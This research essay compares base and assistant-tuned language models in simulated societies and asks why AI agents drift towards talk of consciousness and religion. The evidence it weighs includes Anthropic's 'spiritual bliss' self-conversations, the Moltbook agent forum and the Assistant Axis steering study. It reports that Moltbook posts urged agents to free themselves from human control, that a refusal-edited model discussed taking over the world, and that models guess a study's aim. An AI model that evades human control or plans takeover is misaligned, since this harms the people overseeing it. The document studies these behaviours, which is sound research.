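| Condition | What it requires | For a base-model society |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, preferences or ways of thinking | A separate backstory for each agent |
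| Interaction | Agents respond to one another, not to the researcher's summary of what others did | A separate call per agent, from a shared event log |
| Memory | Agents keep and revise what they know | A diary and permanent notes |
| Minimal control | Prompts don't push agents towards the expected result | Seed turns that don't already contain the outcome, since examples steer as strongly as orders |
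| Unawareness | Agents can't work out what the experiment is testing | A setting that doesn't resemble a famous study |
| Realism | The benchmark is human data, not a theoretical model | A comparable set of human conversations |

To show that the conditions matter, Zhou and colleagues re-ran five published simulations in a framework that met them. A study of fake news had instructed agents to show confirmation bias and reported that 56.1% did, while the re-run found 32.8%. In a study of friendships and enmities, the share of stable patterns fell from 60.7% to 10.9%. The re-runs changed several things at once, so it's unclear which flaw mattered most. A lower figure is also not necessarily closer to human behaviour.

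Base models can fail the unawareness condition for a different reason. GPT-4o and Qwen 3 correctly guessed the aim of 53.1% of the studies from the instructions alone, raising the concern that such models then give the expected answer. A base model has not been trained to satisfy an experimenter, but its training data includes the psychology literature, so if its transcript resembles a well-known experiment, the most probable continuation is that experiment's known result.

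Bin Tareaf shows how to detect whether a model is relying on its memory of a classic game. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or gets nothing. Bin Tareaf changed the rules to give the responder 40 points for refusing, so a responder did better by refusing any offer below 40. Only one of the 12 models moved its threshold, the lowest offer it would accept, to 40. Two moved it part of the way, two moved it in the wrong direction, and three had no consistent threshold. A model has less to remember about an invented scenario, such as a dispute over a village lane. A base-model study that must use a classic game should include a version with changed payoffs.

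A researcher could run the missing experiment with the Olmo 3 models by simulating the same village at every training stage from the base model onwards, with the same backstories, event log and sampling settings, and with both styles of prompt. Before starting, the researcher would choose a few outcomes to measure in each run, such as whether the meeting reached agreement, how far apart the agents' final positions were, and what share of turns left the genre. Ninety runs per condition would be enough to detect moderate differences. The researcher could then compare the runs with transcripts of real parish meetings to see which of the societies, if any, resembles people.

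## Whether the assistant persona brings in the themes of consciousness and religion

When AI agents talk to one another freely, they often discuss whether they are conscious, and on one forum they have set up religions. These themes contaminate a simulation of people, because a simulated person should not wonder whether his memories will survive a restart. The remedy depends on the cause. If the assistant persona brings the themes in, switching to a base model should remove them. If they come from the pretraining text, a base model will produce them too. If they come from the prompts and the people who run the agents, changing the model will make little difference.

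### How often the themes appear

Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, studied nine days of activity on Moltbook, the agents' forum that Goyal and colleagues compared with Reddit. They placed 17,711 of 137,485 posts (12.88%) and 5.77% of comments in a category called "consciousness and agency". Only "security and attacks" was larger, at 13.63% of posts. The six categories overlap, since their shares add up to 55.7% of posts but only 28.7% of posts belong to any of them. Some of the 12.88% are therefore probably about something else, and the word "agency" is likely to come up often on a site for autonomous agents.

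Two other studies grouped the posts by meaning. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) found more than 60 topics in 232,000 posts. The 16 most prominent included consciousness and quasi-religious talk, as well as cryptocurrency, trading, memory files and votes. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sorted post titles into six themes, one of which was agent identity and consciousness. Consciousness is therefore a common subject on Moltbook, but most posts are about other things.

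Religion takes up much less of the forum. Zhang and colleagues counted 50 religious communities. The best known, Crustafarianism, has five tenets, a lobster god called Lorb, and a doctrine that treats consciousness as a kind of molting. Its community had 51 subscribers and 153 posts, about 0.1% of all posts in the data.

The figures are far higher when two copies of one model talk privately. In 2025, Anthropic connected two copies of its assistant Claude Opus 4 with prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness or the nature of their own existence. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, about 96 times on average. Most conversations then moved on to mutual gratitude and cosmic unity, with Sanskrit phrases, strings of emoji and empty messages. Anthropic named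 this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reported that it had not intentionally trained the model to do this. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, the researcher who set up the experiments recalls that basically all the conversations followed this path.

The Claude conversations used phrases and moods from Buddhism and other Eastern traditions but almost never mentioned supernatural beings. Crustafarianism has a god, tenets and a community, so the two may need different explanations.

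Anthropic repeated the test on several models for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview (2026), again with 200 conversations per model. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5% of Claude Opus 4.6's and Mythos Preview's. The bliss ending appeared in 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and in none from the 4.5 generation onwards. 57% of Opus 4.6's conversations shrank to exchanges of single emoji, and 55% of Mythos Preview's finished with a coherent but circular discussion of why the conversation couldn't end.

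The drop from 72% to under 5% overstates the change. Half of Mythos Preview's conversations centred on uncertainty, mostly about the model's own experience. In a typical opening message, one copy asked the other what its experience was like and requested an unrehearsed answer. The newer model still talks about its inner life, but with doubt rather than celebration. Neither Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 nor its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has a section on self-conversations, so it is unclear whether the trend has continued.

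### Three explanations

One explanation is that post-training produces a character that is warm, agreeable and ready to reflect on being an AI. The constitution Anthropic uses to train Claude, for example, describes it as a new kind of entity. When two copies of such a character talk without a task, being an AI is an obvious subject to discuss, and each replies a little more warmly than the other. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares this to having an image generator repeatedly copy its own output until the picture becomes a grotesque caricature.

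A small bias can compound here, as in the earlier example of a judge that prefers warm replies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of opening replies have a spiritual tone and that each turn multiplies the odds of such a tone by 1.2. After n turns the odds are

(0.01/0.99) × 1.2ⁿ

which corresponds to a probability of 3.5% after 7 turns and 71% after 30. If each turn multiplied the odds by only 1.1, the probability after 30 turns would be 15%. A slight change in post-training could therefore remove the bliss ending from most conversations. The model also fits another of Anthropic's observations. When the copies of Opus 4 could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they stopped before the spiritual stage.

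The pretraining data of base models includes science fiction in which machines become conscious and forum arguments about whether chatbots have feelings. If a prompt identifies a speaker as an AI, the most probable continuation may therefore be one in which the speaker wonders about itself. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the agents on Moltbook share beliefs or reproduce patterns from their training data, and Li and colleagues raise the same question.

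*Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) describes a character that Lewis created in 2024 on Butterflies, an app for social-media bots, and designed to apply existentialist philosophy to itself. It posted pictures of a brooding metal figure in a beret. Within hours it became a malevolent AI bent on destroying cities, although it couldn't write the simplest computer program. The plot clearly came from stories, but this was a single bot on an app that invites fiction.

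Many Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, software that works with any language model and keeps the agent's identity in editable files. Lewis describes four of these files. HEARTBEAT.md wakes the agent on a schedule, SOUL.md describes its character, IDENTITY.md describes how it appears to others, and MEMORY.md holds a compressed version of its past. Each time the agent wakes, the model reads about who it is and what it remembers before it writes anything. People also configure the agents, and some tell them what to post. On this account, an agent writes about selfhood because its prompt contains text about selfhood.

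### What moves a model away from the assistant

The best evidence on what happens inside the models comes from Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three assistant-tuned models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, answer 240 questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. For each role, they averaged the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing text. They also averaged the activations when the models answered as themselves. The Assistant Axis is the difference

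v = (average as the default assistant) − (average over the other roles)

The further a reply's activations lie along v, the closer the model is to its default character. In a separate analysis, Lu and colleagues looked for the direction along which the roles differed most, and this direction was nearly the same in every model. Consultants, reviewers and analysts were at one end, and bards, ghosts and hermits were at the other.

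The researchers then added or subtracted a multiple of v while a model was writing, a technique called steering. A slight push away from the assistant made the models more likely to take on other characters. A strong push away from it made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose, while Qwen often invented a human life with a birthplace and years of work experience.

This counts against the simplest form of the persona explanation, in which the assistant is itself a mystic. However, Lu and colleagues also found that talking to the assistant about its own nature moves the model away from the assistant persona. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas, with another model playing the user. The tested models stayed near the assistant end while helping with code or writing, but drifted away when the user was in emotional distress or wanted to discuss AI self-awareness.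 Messages asking the model to describe what its experience was like were among those that moved it furthest.

The most recent user message predicted much of a model's position on the axis (R² of 0.53 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect prediction) but little of the change since its previous reply (R² of 0.10). When two copies of a model talk, each copy's reply is the other's latest user message. Many of Opus 4's conversations opened with a question about what it is like to be an AI, which is the kind of message that causes drift. The second copy's answer may then cause the first to drift too.

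Together, these results suggest that the conversation starts from the AI identity that post-training gives both copies. Discussing that identity moves them away from the assistant persona and towards characters that the base model learned from its pretraining text, which shape how the conversation ends. This is an inference, because Lu and colleagues studied conversations with a simulated user and did not test Claude. The sequence also isn't inevitable, since copies of Mythos Preview asked each other the same kind of question and mostly stayed coherent.

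Lu and colleagues also traced the axis to pretraining. They took the axis from the tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, steered the base versions with it, and had them complete openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the assistant made the base models describe more therapists and consultants and significantly fewer people with a spiritual or religious purpose. Base models can therefore produce spiritual speakers without post-training, but this doesn't show that they would do so often in a simulated village.

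### Self-conversation without refusals

An informal experiment tested whether a model's tendency to refuse requests affects where its conversations end up. The experimenter used the assistant-tuned Gemma 4 31B and a version with weights edited to suppress refusals. Two copies of the same version talked for up to 50 turns, starting from a message that gave them complete freedom.

Both versions tended towards the same loops of farewells and bliss. The edit did change the wording, since a classifier that compared word frequencies could tell which version had written a conversation about 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The versions were easier to tell apart when the opening message encouraged harm. When told to feel free to scheme and deceive, the ordinary version raised safety concerns, while the edited one discussed how to take over the world.

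The bliss loop therefore doesn't depend on refusals, and it isn't unique to Claude. However, the edited model kept a similar persona and the instruction "You are a helpful assistant", so the experiment doesn't rule out the persona explanation. Changing the opening message shifted the edited model's conversations from bliss to conquest, so the seed can strongly affect the theme. The experiment used only one model and one editing method, so it is suggestive at best.

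Meditative text appears late in the Olmo checkpoints, which also gives the persona explanation some support. The pretraining text alone would not account for the timing.

### A base model writes about future assistants

Another experimenter gave the base version of DeepSeek V3.1 a single line announcing a conversation between a human and Claude-5, GPT-5 or Grok-5. None of the three AIs existed when DeepSeek's training data ended. DeepSeek continued the line 50 times for each name, with up to 2,000 tokens per continuation.

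Many continuations were incoherent, and some turned into stories or papers about AI. Others were ordinary, such as an explanation of a pendulum or help with code. Conversations about consciousness, sentience or general intelligence formed one of nine groups, mainly under the name GPT-5. In one, GPT-5 answers that it is conscious. In another, the human begins by calling it a self-aware entity and asks what body it would like. The model had already introduced GPT-5 as the world's first full artificial intelligence, and this description shaped what followed.

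In a third conversation, the supposed human also sounds like a language model. The two speakers praise each other's thinking in increasingly grand terms, until the human calls them "two intelligences, forged through a fractal process". The tone is close to that of the conversations between copies of Opus 4, and a base model wrote both parts.

These results support the pretraining explanation, since a base model wrote conscious machine characters without being asked to. They don't show how often it does so, because the experimenter picked striking examples and published no counts for the groups. Some conversations were about pendulums and code, which suggests that even with an AI character, the theme is only one possibility among many. The prompt asked for a human talking to an assistant, so the experiment can't show what a society of AI characters would discuss if a base model wrote them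 all.

### Identity files and human operators on Moltbook

The set-up explains the details of Crustafarianism better than the other two accounts do. The religion's promise of lasting memory depends on backing up SOUL.md, and its image of consciousness as molting echoes the names Moltbook and Moltbot, an earlier name for OpenClaw. A model without these files or this platform would be unlikely to invent this particular faith.

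There is also evidence of human influence on Moltbook. Activity peaked during North American and European business hours, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that people run most agents interactively. They found signs of coordination in 13.7% of agents, including shared naming patterns and duplicate posts. The four highest-scoring posts all tried to manipulate other agents, and some urged them to "awaken" and free themselves from human control. Of the replies to posts that Zhang and colleagues classed as attacks, 17% discussed the philosophy and only 7.5% gave warnings. A few operators interested in this subject could start a large share of the discussion.

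Repetition in long conversations can't account for much of the talk on Moltbook. Zhang and colleagues found that 88.8% of the comments they examined replied directly to a post, and no thread was more than four replies deep. The agents that used the most identity language interacted with 38% fewer partners than the group that used the next most. Votes and memory files might amplify a theme even without long conversations. One cluster that Li and colleagues labelled consisted of agents discussing sentience to win votes.

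Lewis gives reasons not to attribute these themes entirely to operators. The study selected three agents whose timing and other machine signatures rule out human authorship, and these agents still reasoned about their own continuity. They also used religious and philosophical ideas as engineering tools. Some agents checked software and memories by adapting the chains of transmission that Islamic scholars use to authenticate sayings of the Prophet. The Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about a ship whose parts are all replaced, served as a model for staying the same agent across restarts. A keyword search would count such posts as religion or philosophy, although the agents were solving a practical problem created by their memory files.

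Anthropic's copies talked about consciousness with no identity files, no votes and almost no prompt, so the set-up can't be necessary for it. But the prompt was not neutral. Telling a model that it has complete freedom raises the question of what it is free from, and Opus 4 greeted "another AI" in its opening messages. Even when automated safety tests gave Opus 4 specific tasks or roles, including harmful ones, it entered the bliss state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions.

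### The test that would decide between them

Each of these experiments either varies one factor or varies several without separating their effects. A better test would run a base model and its assistant-tuned version on the same two prompts, one presenting the characters as people and the other as AI systems. For the Mill Lane meeting, the human version would keep Maria, Peter and Aisha as they are. In the AI version, they would be software agents that negotiate for the council, the farm and the shop, with the same names, opinions and private facts. Neither version would include the line "You are a helpful assistant".

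Controlling for the set-up requires two opening seeds in each of the four cells, making eight conditions. Each seed should be worded the same in every cell, as far as the characters allow. A loaded seed could invite the speakers to talk about anything they like and give each one a file about who they are and what they remember. A neutral seed would begin with the agenda item and contain nothing about freedom, identity or memory. No person should intervene once a run has started.

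The outcome is the share of runs in which consciousness or religion becomes the main topic. The human rate, taken from comparable meetings, won't be zero, since villagers may well discuss the church roof. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | Tuned model, AI characters | Tuned model, human characters | Base model, AI characters | Base model, human characters | Effect of a neutral seed |
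|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant persona | High | Somewhat raised, more so as characters drift | Near the human rate | Human rate | Tuned cells fall but stay above the human rate |
| Pretraining text | High | Human rate | High | Human rate | AI cells stay high |
| Set-up | High with a loaded seed | High with a loaded seed | High with a loaded seed | High with a loaded seed | All four cells fall to the human rate |

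The base model with AI characters is the most informative cell, because the persona and pretraining explanations disagree about it most. One number summarises the comparison. If p is the share of runs in a cell, calculate

D = (p_tuned,AI − p_tuned,human) − (p_base,AI − p_base,human)

If the persona explanation is right, D should be clearly positive, because calling the characters AI systems has a larger effect on the tuned model. The pretraining explanation predicts a D near zero with large differences inside both brackets, and the set-up explanation predicts that D and both differences are near zero. Estimating D takes many runs because it combines the errors of four cells. Its standard error can reach 0.22 with 20 runs per cell and is at most 0.11 with 90.

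The causes could also combine, as the results above suggest they do. For instance, the persona might raise the subject and a loaded seed might keep it going. The tuned model with AI characters would then score high only with the loaded seed, and the other cells would stay near the human rate.

Lu and colleagues offer a further test within the tuned cells. Their method, activation capping, stops a model from moving too far from the assistant. At chosen layers of the network it replaces the activations h with

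h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along the axis and τ is the lowest position allowed. If the position is above τ, nothing changes. Otherwise the formula adds back the shortfall. Capping cut harmful replies to prompts that used role-play to get past safety training by nearly 60%, without reducing performance on tests of ability. If two capped copies still discussed consciousness but no longer became mystical, this would support the view that the persona supplies the subject and drift supplies the style.

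Published work fills the four cells very unevenly:

| Cell | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned model, AI characters | Anthropic's self-conversations, the Gemma and Olmo experiments, Moltbook | Runs with a neutral seed |
| Tuned model, human characters | Simulated patients, debaters and townspeople | Counts of the two themes |
| Base model, AI characters | The DeepSeek continuations | Counts, several AI speakers, long runs |
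| Base model, human characters | Single replies and single decisions | A free-running society, and counts |

Many studies have simulated human characters with a tuned model, but they measured other things. They describe the characters drifting back toward the helpful assistant, with no sign of mysticism. If this pattern holds, presenting the agents as people may keep out most talk of consciousness even on a tuned model, but the characters would be too helpful.

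### The assistant inside a recent base model

The test assumes that a base model has no assistant persona, which is less true of recent models because web text collected since late 2022 contains many conversations with assistants, posted by users in articles, forums and code repositories. In one of the DeepSeek continuations, the simulated GPT-5 begins with "As an AI language model, I don't have feelings", a stock phrase of early chat assistants. The model had no post-training, so it learned the phrase from pretraining.

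Developers also add machine-written text on purpose, as K2-Horizon's did. Anthropic's cards for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and for Claude Opus 5 list synthetic data from other models as part of their training data. Brach and colleagues warn that agents' posts on Moltbook, which link heavily to one another, could end up in future web crawls. Models trained on those crawls would learn that AI agents on forums discuss their consciousness and start churches.

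Pretraining data can include transcripts of AI assistants, which makes the persona and pretraining explanations harder to tell apart. If a 2026 base model wrote AI characters who thanked each other for existing, the source could be science fiction from 1960 or transcripts of Claude from 2025. Lu and colleagues found that the Assistant Axis mostly predates post-training, but both of their base models date from 2024 and may have learned some of it from published assistant conversations.

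Testing an older base model would help to separate the two sources. The pretraining text of Llama-2-70B, which Moon and colleagues used to write some of their backstories, ends in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release. It contains fiction and arguments about machine minds, but few conversations with modern assistants. If Llama-2-70B's AI characters discussed consciousness as often as those of a recent base model, the older text would be enough to explain the theme. If only the recent model's characters discussed it, that model most likely learned the theme from assistants' own writing.

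Llama-2-70B can process only about 4,000 tokens at once, half the 8,000-token context suggested earlier for each agent. The comparison would need shorter backstories and scenes for both models, since an effect of context length could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of training text.
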